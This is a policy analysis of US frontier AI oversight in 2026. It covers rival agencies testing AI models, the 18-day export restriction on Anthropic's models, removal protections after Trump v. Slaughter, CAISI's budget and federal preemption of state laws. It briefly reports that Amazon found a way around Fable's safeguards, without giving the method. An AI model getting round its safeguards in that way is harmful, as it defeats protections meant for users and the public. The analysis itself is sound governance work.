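Legislators can create such defenders on purpose. The legal scholars Levinson and Sachs point out that politicians can entrench a policy without changing any formal rule by choosing policies that strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents. *Persistent unilateral action* uses a mathematical model to argue that presidents can do this too. A group too weak to get a law passed may persuade a sympathetic president to act alone, and the resulting policy can reduce opposition enough to last.

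Biden's AI order had little time to win defenders. People have to invest in a policy before they will defend it, and Maltzman and Shipan point out in their project description that people have little reason to invest in complying with a law they expect to disappear. When the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report regularly, the election was two months away and the Republican Party had promised to end the whole order. A company that built an expensive reporting system then would have been betting on a Democratic victory.

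Outside auditors would have the most to lose from the repeal of a law such as the FRONTIER Act, because much of their business with AI developers would depend on its requirements. A similar requirement brought accounting firms a lot of new work after 2002, when Congress responded to accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom by making outside auditors check public companies' financial controls. That requirement still applies to large companies, but in 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller ones, which had complained about the cost. AI auditors would be a weaker lobby than accounting firms, because they would have only a handful of clients, and a firm that campaigned for strict audits could lose one to a more accommodating competitor.

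Repeal would mainly save frontier developers money. Those that already publish safety plans might want to keep a rule that holds their competitors to the same standard, and Anthropic's large donation to Public First shows that at least one developer will pay to support regulation. But the state laws mainly require plans and reports, which a company could stop producing without abandoning any major investment.

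The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would give developers a better reason to defend it, because repealing the whole act would also end its limits on state law. Trahan's proposed federal floor would remove that incentive by letting states set stricter rules. Her version would protect more people if it passed, but fewer companies would oppose its repeal. Under the July version, companies could still lobby Congress to drop the audits and keep the limits on states, much as Congress removed parts of the Affordable Care Act and left the rest.

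Some officials would also lose authority. New York's attorney general is elected and can campaign against repeal of the law that the office's new AI unit enforces. Federal testing staff have less freedom to object, since they work for the administration that would be cutting their program. AI company employees in California would lose SB 53's protections for reporting serious dangers. There are few of them, but journalists and legislators would listen to them because they know what happens inside the companies.

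The people a safety rule is meant to protect are the hardest to organize, partly because they cannot see the benefit. Social Security recipients notice at once if their payments stop, but people who avoid an AI accident because a company tested its model properly will never find out. Leading the Future, by contrast, was already campaigning before New York's or Illinois's law took effect.

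## Rival federal agencies and the testing of AI models

A safety rule can lose its effect even if the same party stays in power, because the agency that runs it can lose influence to other agencies. No single federal agency is in charge of advanced AI models. During 2026, several agencies competed over who should test the models, who should see the results and who should decide how to respond.

### How agencies share authority

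The legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi use the term "shared regulatory space" for areas where several agencies have a role. In a 2012 article they described different ways of dividing the work, which affect how fast the government acts, whom the public can blame and how well a policy survives.

Agencies have overlapping powers when more than one can do the same job. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, for example, can both sue to stop a merger. Overlap lets the quicker agency act without waiting for the other, and the work can continue if a new administration cuts one of them. But when neither acts, each can claim that it expected the other to. People who want to close one of the agencies can also point to the duplication as a reason.

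Agencies have related powers when each does a different part of a larger task. CAISI tests AI models but cannot restrict them, while another part of the Commerce Department can restrict their export but doesn't test them. Each office can do its own part quickly, but the result depends on whether the officials who can restrict exports receive the test findings and take them into account. If CAISI closed, the department could still restrict exports, but its officials would know less about which models to restrict.

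Other decisions need several agencies' consent. For instance, the departments of State, Defense and Energy all review applications for export licenses. Joint review is slow, and outsiders may not find out which department delayed a decision. But a decision that needs every agency's consent to reverse is likely to last longer than one that a single official can withdraw.

Freeman and Rossi think improving coordination between agencies often works better than merging them. They suggest tools such as duties to consult, written agreements between agencies and joint rules. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, relies heavily on consultation.

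### Who can compel a company

The White House order gave three departments 60 days to design a voluntary testing scheme: the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency). They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department. The NSA's director decides which models count as a "covered frontier model," based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not name CAISI, but the commerce secretary takes part in the consultation through CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

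Trump postponed signing the executive order in May, reportedly after calls from his former AI czar David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, but some in the industry wanted only 14 (the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The final text added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult.

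The order's test covers only cyber capabilities. CAISI also checks whether models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, so a model dangerous only in those ways could fall outside the order's scheme. Outsiders cannot easily tell how officials handle such cases. The administration completed the scheme's details in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but still had not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

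| Office | Role in overseeing advanced models | Power over AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, now CAISSI (Commerce) | Tests models under agreements with developers | Can only ask |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce) | Controls exports | Can compel by requiring a license, though lawyers dispute whether this power covers access to AI models |
| National Security Agency (Pentagon) | Decides which models the June order covers | Can only ask for access under the order |
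| Director of National Intelligence | Coordinates the intelligence agencies and leads the Super Intelligence Force | Can only ask |
| National Cyber Director (White House) | Coordinates cybersecurity policy and advises on which models the order covers | Can only ask |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (White House) | Advises the president on AI | Can only ask |
| Treasury | Helps design the testing scheme and runs a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Can only ask under the order, but can impose sanctions under other laws |
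| Pentagon, as a customer | Buys AI for military use | Can set contract terms or stop buying |

Treasury's sanctions are a doubtful tool for restricting an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the law behind such sanctions exempts "informational materials," and a company could argue that an AI model's answers qualify.

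The Pentagon's influence comes largely from its contracts. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Earlier that year the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. A judge threw out the Pentagon's directive, as Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reports.

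### CAISI's three names and many bosses

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and criticized regulation "used under the guise of national security." The institute's main work hardly changed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan gave CAISI the lead on testing models for national security risks.

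Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, became director of CAISI in April 2026. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but the White House forced him out after four days. Officials reportedly objected to his ties to Anthropic, which was still in its dispute with the Pentagon. Chris Fall replaced him. Around the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and science office director Michael Kratsios, to help manage CAISI.

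Under Fall, CAISI briefly seemed to be gaining influence. On May 5 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which extended its access to all the leading American developers' models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none. This lets testers measure what a model can do if someone gets around its safeguards. The agreements also let experts from other agencies take part in the tests and allowed testing in classified facilities.

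Hindustan Times reports that White House officials then told CAISI to remove the announcement from its website while they finished the June order. Within days of the signing, Cairncross and others told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order. Some of their colleagues were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In Freeman and Rossi's terms, the order had created overlapping powers, and the newer group had stronger support in the White House. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, urged officials to preserve CAISI's role.

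Fall resigned in July after three months. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In November the head of NIST was still filling in as director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

CAISI became CAISSI after Trump ordered agencies on September 29 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in many official documents. Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on the technology, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its leader, Jay Clayton, had become director of national intelligence only in August. He was previously a federal prosecutor and chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

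The task force also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) also lists the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, a Pentagon technology official and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend what the government should do about AI, including how to handle incident reports.

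On October 12, CNA relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Cairncross lost his job soon after the midterms. Trump supported firing him because he lacked the right credentials, a person familiar with the decision said in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. His replacement, Kirsten Davies, had been the Pentagon's chief information officer. By then, Stephen Miller had succeeded Susie Wiles as White House chief of staff. Within about two months, CAISSI's staff and the task force had each gained a new superior, and neither change needed a vote or a new law.

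On December 3 members of the task force met the AI companies that had signed the voluntary September accord and agreed on dates for some of its steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form an internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

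### The 18-day restriction on Anthropic's models

Trump's June order stated that its testing scheme did not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving foreigners access to two of its models. He could do this because he relied on export law rather than the order.

The models were Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for public use. Soon after Anthropic released Fable, Amazon told the government that it had found a way around the safeguards (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses.

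On June 12, Lutnick issued an "is-informed letter," which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs an export license. According to Just Security, the department has regularly used such letters to limit sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This one covered every foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it turned off both models for everyone.

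It is still unclear who really made the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the department had not consulted other agencies and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). An is-informed letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. According to Transformer, the real contest was among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick, who signed the letter, seems to have had less influence than some of them.

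Accounts of CAISI's role also differ. Kessler said the decision rested on an evaluation of the models' risks and, when a member of Congress asked who had done it, pointed to CAISI. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic turned it off, but that its findings had little effect on the outcome. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have had CAISI's results but decided mainly for other reasons. CAISI was no longer publishing its assessments, so nobody outside the government could compare its findings with the decision.

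The legal basis was also weak in places. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is a law that lets Commerce set temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets it require licenses when a product might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The regulation's focus on particular countries is hard to reconcile with a rule that covered Canadians and Chinese alike.

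A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The user gets answers but never receives the model's weights or code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the export-control bureau advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because export rules generally do not treat giving software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person could work out parts of its source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but Commerce withdrew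 the restrictions before the month ended, so a court may never answer the question.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed selected American organizations that run or protect critical infrastructure to use Mythos again. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles had pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Four days later Lutnick lifted the license requirement for both models. Hindustan Times reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future model releases and report malicious activity. No statute required these things, but the government got Anthropic to promise them by cutting off access to its best products.

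The restrictions probably made the voluntary scheme in the June order more effective. When a Democratic congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate, he answered that developers now knew the bureau had tools "to limit the dissemination of the models." OpenAI had already limited its GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners at the administration's request. It objected to making this the normal process, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about the government "picking the customers."

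Speed was the main advantage of letting one department act alone. If Amazon's discovery had been as serious as officials feared, a review by four departments could have taken too long. But acting alone also let Lutnick drop the restrictions after 18 days without publishing the evidence for imposing or lifting them. A developer that receives such a letter has reason to try to win over the president's advisers as well as fix its model. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by law and "grounded in technical facts."

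### Independence and influence

People who want strong AI testing disagree about whether CAISSI should be closer to the White House. Critics told ABC News that the administration could tone down or change the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think contact with the president's advisers could bring the center more prominence and perhaps a larger budget.

In June, CAISI had skilled testers and access to the model, but officials with better connections made the decision. This is an argument for moving the center closer to those officials, who might have taken its results more seriously if it had reported directly to them. The Commerce Department was also never an ideal home for the center, because the department's main purpose is to promote economic growth. Transformer reports that some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense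 or State Department, where national security would come first.

So far, though, White House involvement has mostly reduced CAISSI's independence. White House officials removed Burns, took down the announcement of the May agreements and stopped the public reports. The expected gain in influence also depends on particular people. Three of CAISSI's senior staff were supposed to report partly to Cairncross, who then lost his position. The evidence against the critics would be stronger if CAISSI found a serious danger and the White House delayed a release because of it, over the developer's objections.

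### Whether overlapping testers make a safer system

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication can make government more reliable, much as a car is safer with two separate brake circuits. If each circuit has a one in ten chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a hundred. Having two offices test the same AI models could make testing more reliable in the same way, though it may look wasteful.

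The same calculation works for AI testing. Suppose that CAISI and the NSA each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If their tests are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If there is also a 10% chance that the White House tells both offices to ignore the danger, the chance of failure rises to about 14% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04), and most of that comes from the White House's authority over both. A second tester is still worth having, since a single tester facing the same White House risk would fail 28% of the time.

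Overlap also has drawbacks. If each office wrongly objects to 10% of safe models and either one can block a release, together they will block 19% of safe models, and companies would reasonably complain. Requiring both offices to object before a release is blocked would cut the figure to 1%, but it would let a dangerous model through whenever either office missed the problem, which in this example is 36% of the time. Overlap may also make people less careful because they know someone else is on guard, as the political scientist Scott Sagan argued in a 2004 article on nuclear security.

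CAISI and the NSA are not very independent of each other, since the president controls both. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which also tests American models, is a better example of Landau's second brake circuit. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported its findings privately. Even so, the White House could not have told the British testers to stop. State regulators are similarly independent, though they do less technical testing.

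### Protection from dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress has often tried to make agencies independent by allowing the president to dismiss their leaders only for a specific reason, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot protect members of the Federal Trade Commission in this way. The ruling overturned a 1935 decision, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, that had allowed such protection, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

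The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the officials who use it on his behalf. Agencies use executive power when they make rules for private companies, decide cases against them or sue them in the government's name. A new AI commission would almost certainly do at least one of these things, so Congress probably could not protect its members from dismissal. The Court upheld job protection for Federal Reserve governors on the same day, but it relied on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition," which a new AI agency would lack.

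CAISSI might have a better chance because it only tests models and gives advice. Its director would probably be at most an "inferior officer," who works under a superior such as the commerce secretary. The Court did not decide whether Congress can still limit the dismissal of such officers. Congress may therefore be able to protect a testing office only if the office has little power over companies, and officials can more easily ignore such an office.

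Job protection would also have solved only some of CAISI's problems in 2026. It might have kept Burns in office, but Fall resigned. It would not have stopped the White House from ending the public reports or asking staff to answer to its own officials.

Congress could also require the Senate to confirm CAISI's director, although the post might then stay empty for months. If it created an AI commission with members from both parties, it could require at least one vote from the minority party before the commission acts. This would make it harder for an administration to weaken safety standards, but would also let the minority block an urgent restriction on a dangerous model. Congress also needs to be careful about the powers it gives such a commission because, as Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter*, taking powers back from an agency would probably require enough votes to override a veto.

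For a testing office, a legal duty to publish may be more useful than job protection. Congress could require CAISSI to release a summary of every assessment by a fixed deadline and send the classified details to the relevant committees. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, though a rule written for one office could face a challenge. The president could still dismiss the director, but a missing report would be obvious once the deadline passed. In 2026 the reports stopped in June, and Congress did not ask about them until August.

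## How unstable budgets weaken oversight

A legal duty to publish assessments would achieve little if the office that tests AI models could not afford to test them properly. That office depends on funding that Congress sets each year and the White House can then withhold. Most budget documents still use its older name, CAISI.

### How money reaches a federal office

CAISI has no authorizing law of its own, so its money comes out of the annual appropriation for its parent body, NIST. A statement accompanying the spending act sets out how NIST should divide the total. For fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 through September 2026, the statement set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million of that for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ, a service that tracks spending bills. NIST could therefore give CAISI less than $10 million.

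Congress has until October 1 to pass the year's 12 appropriations bills. If it misses that date, it can pass a continuing resolution, which usually keeps agencies at their existing funding levels and stops them from starting new programs. Without a continuing resolution, agencies that have no money shut down. Fiscal year 2026 began with a 43-day shutdown, the longest in US history, according to NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown*. Trump signed NIST's full-year appropriation on January 23, 2026, almost four months late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). CAISI then had its money for the year. The Department of Homeland Security, which is funded by a different bill, shut down for 76 days starting in February.

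After the president signs an appropriation, the White House budget office still has to release the money. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), lists an executive branch review of the agency's 2026 spending plan in its budget timeline. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 requires presidents to spend what Congress appropriates unless Congress agrees to cancel it. A president who asks for a cancellation may hold the money for 45 days while Congress decides. If he asks in the last weeks of the fiscal year, money available only for that year can expire before the 45 days are over.

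Trump used a "pocket rescission" to cancel about $4.9 billion in foreign aid in August 2025. *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (Akin, 2026) reports that the two Democrats in line to lead the appropriations committees consider the practice illegal.

The administration also appears to be withholding science funds at several agencies, according to an analysis by advocates described in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who is set to chair the House Science Committee, said university leaders had told her they could not admit doctoral students because they had no research money. These cases involve research grants, but CAISI's money passes through the same White House budget office.

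An administration can also stop an agency from hiring without cutting its budget. Trump froze most civilian hiring on his first day back in office in January 2025 and kept it frozen for about nine months.

### CAISI's budget for 2026 and 2027

Transformer puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million. This combines the $10 million appropriation with $5 million from a $10 million loan spread over two years. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies.

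When the loan runs out, CAISI's yearly funding will fall by a third even if Congress cuts nothing. CAISI may also have to pay the money back. Since May 2025, the fund that made the loan has given priority to projects that repay in full, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. Full repayment would cost CAISI a whole year's appropriation. If it repaid over five years, for example, it would have $8 million a year left. CAISI also can't count on another loan, because the fund's own budget is erratic. Congress gave the fund $1 billion in 2021, took back $100 million in fiscal 2024 and provided $5 million in fiscal 2026.

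Several larger figures appear in debates about CAISI, but none of them is money it can spend yet.

| Amount per year | What it is | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | The stopgap continues roughly this rate |
| About $15 million | The appropriation plus half of the loan | CAISI's funding for 2026 |
| $20 million | Authorization in the AI Security and Innovation Act | The bill has passed a House committee |
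| $27 million to $28 million | White House request for fiscal 2027 | Congress has not passed the spending bill |
| $100 million | Authorization in the June draft of the Great American AI Act | The sponsors split the draft into separate bills |

The White House request would nearly triple CAISI's appropriation. The House Science Committee's hearing document *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) reports an increase of $16.053 million, to $27 million, with 34 new positions for AI work. Gates and Szakal give the total as $28 million. The difference is probably the $0.947 million that the hearing document lists separately as adjustments.

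About $5 million of the increase was for work that included "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models." The White House sent Congress this request in April, two months before officials told CAISI to stop publishing.

The same request would expand CAISI but cut NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations, including universities and technology companies, asked House appropriators to increase funding for both NIST and CAISI (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). Three weeks later, the committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). According to Gates and Szakal, the bill would give the laboratory programs $725.4 million, slightly less than the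 White House requested.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its version on November 12. By the end of that month, none of the 12 spending bills for fiscal 2027 had become law, and the government was running on a stopgap that expires on December 11, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Another stopgap is likely. Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that the administration has suggested one lasting until March 31, while some Democrats want it to end in February.

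A stopgap until March 31 would cover half the fiscal year. At the current rate, CAISI would receive about $5 million from its appropriation in that time. If Congress then approved $27 million for the full year, the office would have $22 million for the remaining six months, more than four times what it had for the first six. It would struggle to hire 34 people and spend the money well that quickly, although the act might let it carry some over. To start growing sooner, CAISI would need an exception in the stopgap, like those the White House has requested for missile defense and fighting wildfires.

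### The AI Security and Innovation Act and its $20 million ceiling

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give CAISI a statutory basis and rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council. This access might have helped in June 2026, when CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models.

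The bill has other weaknesses. It allows but does not require the director to publish evaluations, so officials could stop publication again. It also has a sunset clause that ends the center's legal basis five years after enactment, even though the bill authorizes money through fiscal 2032. If Trump signed it in December 2026, that legal basis would expire in December 2031, less than three months into fiscal 2032.

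The bill authorizes $20 million a year because of a House procedural rule. Transformer reports that bills cannot authorize more for an agency than the House Appropriations Committee's ceiling, currently $20 million for CAISI. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called this "insufficient." Roll Call reports that he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, also favored a higher figure and promised to settle the amount later.

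CAISI already gets money without an authorization, so appropriators could give it more than $20 million. House rules let members object to spending above an authorized level, but the House often waives those rules. Members could still cite a low authorization to argue against the White House's own request, which is at least $7 million higher.

The $100 million in the June draft was meant to fund a much broader role for CAISI. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would have given it at least 17 duties, including work on labeling AI-generated content and analyzing developers' audit reports. CAISI would also have licensed and overseen the auditors. The $20 million bill mostly continues CAISI's current work of testing models under voluntary agreements, so the two sums don't show how much more Congress might pay for the same services.

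### Six times or eight times as much in Britain

Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, while ABC News puts its annual budget at about eight times CAISI's. The two outlets appear to use different figures for CAISI. Six times $15 million, which includes the loan, is $90 million, and eight times the $10 million appropriation is $80 million. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

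The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. By Transformer's figures, its budget per employee is a little less than twice CAISI's, which leaves more for salaries, computing and outside research.

### What uncertain money does to a testing office

CAISI competes for staff with AI companies that pay far more, and it cannot promise that a new job will still have funding in two years. The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the Commerce Department pay technical experts up to the vice president's salary, but only 15 of them. Obernolte proposed removing the 15-person limit, then withdrew the amendment because he did not know the right number.

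Uncertain funding also favors short projects. CAISI can test one new model in a few weeks, but it might need several years to find out whether a type of safeguard keeps working as models improve. A manager who doesn't know next year's budget has good reason to choose the quick test, and may avoid a long computing contract even if it is cheaper per hour.

An AI agent can behave differently each time it attempts a task, so testers need enough computing to run the same test many times. An office that cannot pay for enough runs has to accept less certain results or ask the developer for free computing. CAISI already relies on companies for access to unreleased models. If it also relied on them for computing, a developer could limit a test without openly refusing it.

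The available evidence does not show how much unstable budgets have weakened oversight. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so a small office can test many models. Since June, outsiders have had few ways to judge the quality of its work. ABC News reports that staff have left, but White House interference could explain the departures just as well as budget problems could.

### Whether money matters without legal power

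Transformer argues that even a budget as large as its British counterpart's might not give CAISI the authority to do its job. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that with $20 million, CAISI could do what it does now "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more."

The June dispute over Anthropic's models supports this view, because a larger budget might only have produced more test results that officials overlooked.

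But the British institute cannot regulate companies either, and the safety documents for several American models still list weaknesses it found. Developers have their own reasons to fix a flaw once someone shows it to them, so good testing can make models safer even when nobody can order a company to act. The institute also has influence inside government. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. Finding problems takes money, and legal power matters most when a company or an official would rather ignore them.

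### Multi-year money and industry fees

Congress could give CAISI several years of funding at once, as it has done for other programs. According to the Congressional Research Service, two earlier laws, on infrastructure and gun violence, made $1.391 billion available in fiscal 2026 to agencies covered by the same spending bill as CAISI. Multi-year funding would keep CAISI running when a budget is late, and a president could not make the money expire by withholding it for a few weeks in September. A later Congress could still take the money back, as happened with the Technology Modernization Fund. Congress would also have less opportunity each year to demand changes if the office was performing badly.

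Fees from AI companies could also fund CAISI. The FRONTIER Act's top tier covers developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. If five such companies split a $100 million annual budget equally, each would pay $20 million a year, or at most 0.6% of its average annual AI spending.

An office funded by fees still depends on the annual budget. Merger filing fees covered the entire $310 million budget of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in fiscal 2026, but Congress still sets how much the division may spend. The administration has requested 21% less for 2027, according to Congressional Research Service figures.

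Fees can also give companies influence over their regulator. Drug companies pay much of the Food and Drug Administration's cost of reviewing new medicines. Congress has to renew those fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates goals with the industry, such as how fast it will review applications. AI companies would have even more influence if only five of them paid for CAISI. The fees would also have to be compulsory, or a company could avoid them by refusing to have its models tested.

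A smaller change would be to guarantee CAISI a minimum budget. Lofgren wants spending laws to be "more prescriptive" about how agencies use their money. The next act could give CAISI "no less than" a certain amount instead of "up to" $10 million. A minimum in the act itself would be harder to ignore than one in the accompanying statement. The act would still need 60 Senate votes and Trump's signature, but the White House has already asked for $27 million.

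## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

State attorneys general can penalize companies, which CAISSI could not do even with a larger budget. Since 2025, the White House and Republican leaders in Congress have tried to override the state laws that grant this power, but by the end of November 2026 they had not removed any state's safety law for frontier developers.

### How federal law displaces state law

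The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can use this power most clearly by passing a statute that explicitly bars states from regulating a subject, which lawyers call express preemption. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives two examples. When Congress deregulated airlines, it barred states from regulating their prices, routes and services. The Clean Air Act largely stops states from setting emissions limits for new cars without a federal waiver.

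Express preemption already affects some state AI laws. A 1996 federal statute protects internet platforms from liability for what their users post and overrides inconsistent state laws. In August 2025 a federal judge relied on it to strike down a California law that made large platforms block or label deceptive AI-generated election content. The statute does not cover safety plans or incident reports, so it provides little basis for challenging state laws on frontier developers.

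Congress can also displace state law by regulating a field so thoroughly that it leaves states no room. Nuclear safety is the standard example. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate it, though California could still halt new reactors for economic reasons. No federal statute regulates frontier AI nearly as thoroughly as nuclear safety.

The third route, conflict preemption, applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law or when the state law interferes with what Congress intended. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit against Honda for selling a car without a driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices. The case shows that a binding federal regulation can also override state law, if Congress gave the agency the power to make it.

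An executive order cannot override state AI laws by itself, because it instructs federal officials and cannot create a power that Congress has not granted. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that George W. Bush could not override Texas law with a memorandum telling state courts to follow an international court's judgment. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, applied the same reasoning to AI in MS NOW's *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI*, saying that without action by Congress the president has "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws or punish states for passing them.

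The Justice Department can also argue that a state law is unconstitutional even if no federal law conflicts with it. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. Developers sell the same AI model nationwide, so changing it to satisfy one state often affects users everywhere.

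That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states, but the justices refused to invalidate a law merely because it had large effects elsewhere. California's SB 53 applies the same rules to developers inside and outside the state. A challenger would therefore probably have to show that the burden of publishing plans and reporting incidents clearly outweighs the benefit of preventing a catastrophe.

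### The ten-year moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

Republicans first tried to override state AI laws through Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of these laws. Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority through reconciliation, a procedure not subject to the filibuster. Provisions in such a bill must affect federal spending or revenue, so senators tied the moratorium to broadband funding.

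Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter version of the moratorium with Ted Cruz of Texas, its main supporter in the Senate. She then withdrew her support and led the effort to remove the whole provision. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

The 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium did not all oppose preemption, since Cruz was one of them. After the deal with Blackburn collapsed, the moratorium's supporters expected to lose and had nothing to gain from a recorded vote for an unpopular provision. A photograph in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) shows Cruz beside Trump in the Oval Office five months later, at the signing of an order against state AI laws. In March 2026, Blackburn released a draft federal AI bill whose full title refers to eliminating "Regulatory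 Interstate Chaos."

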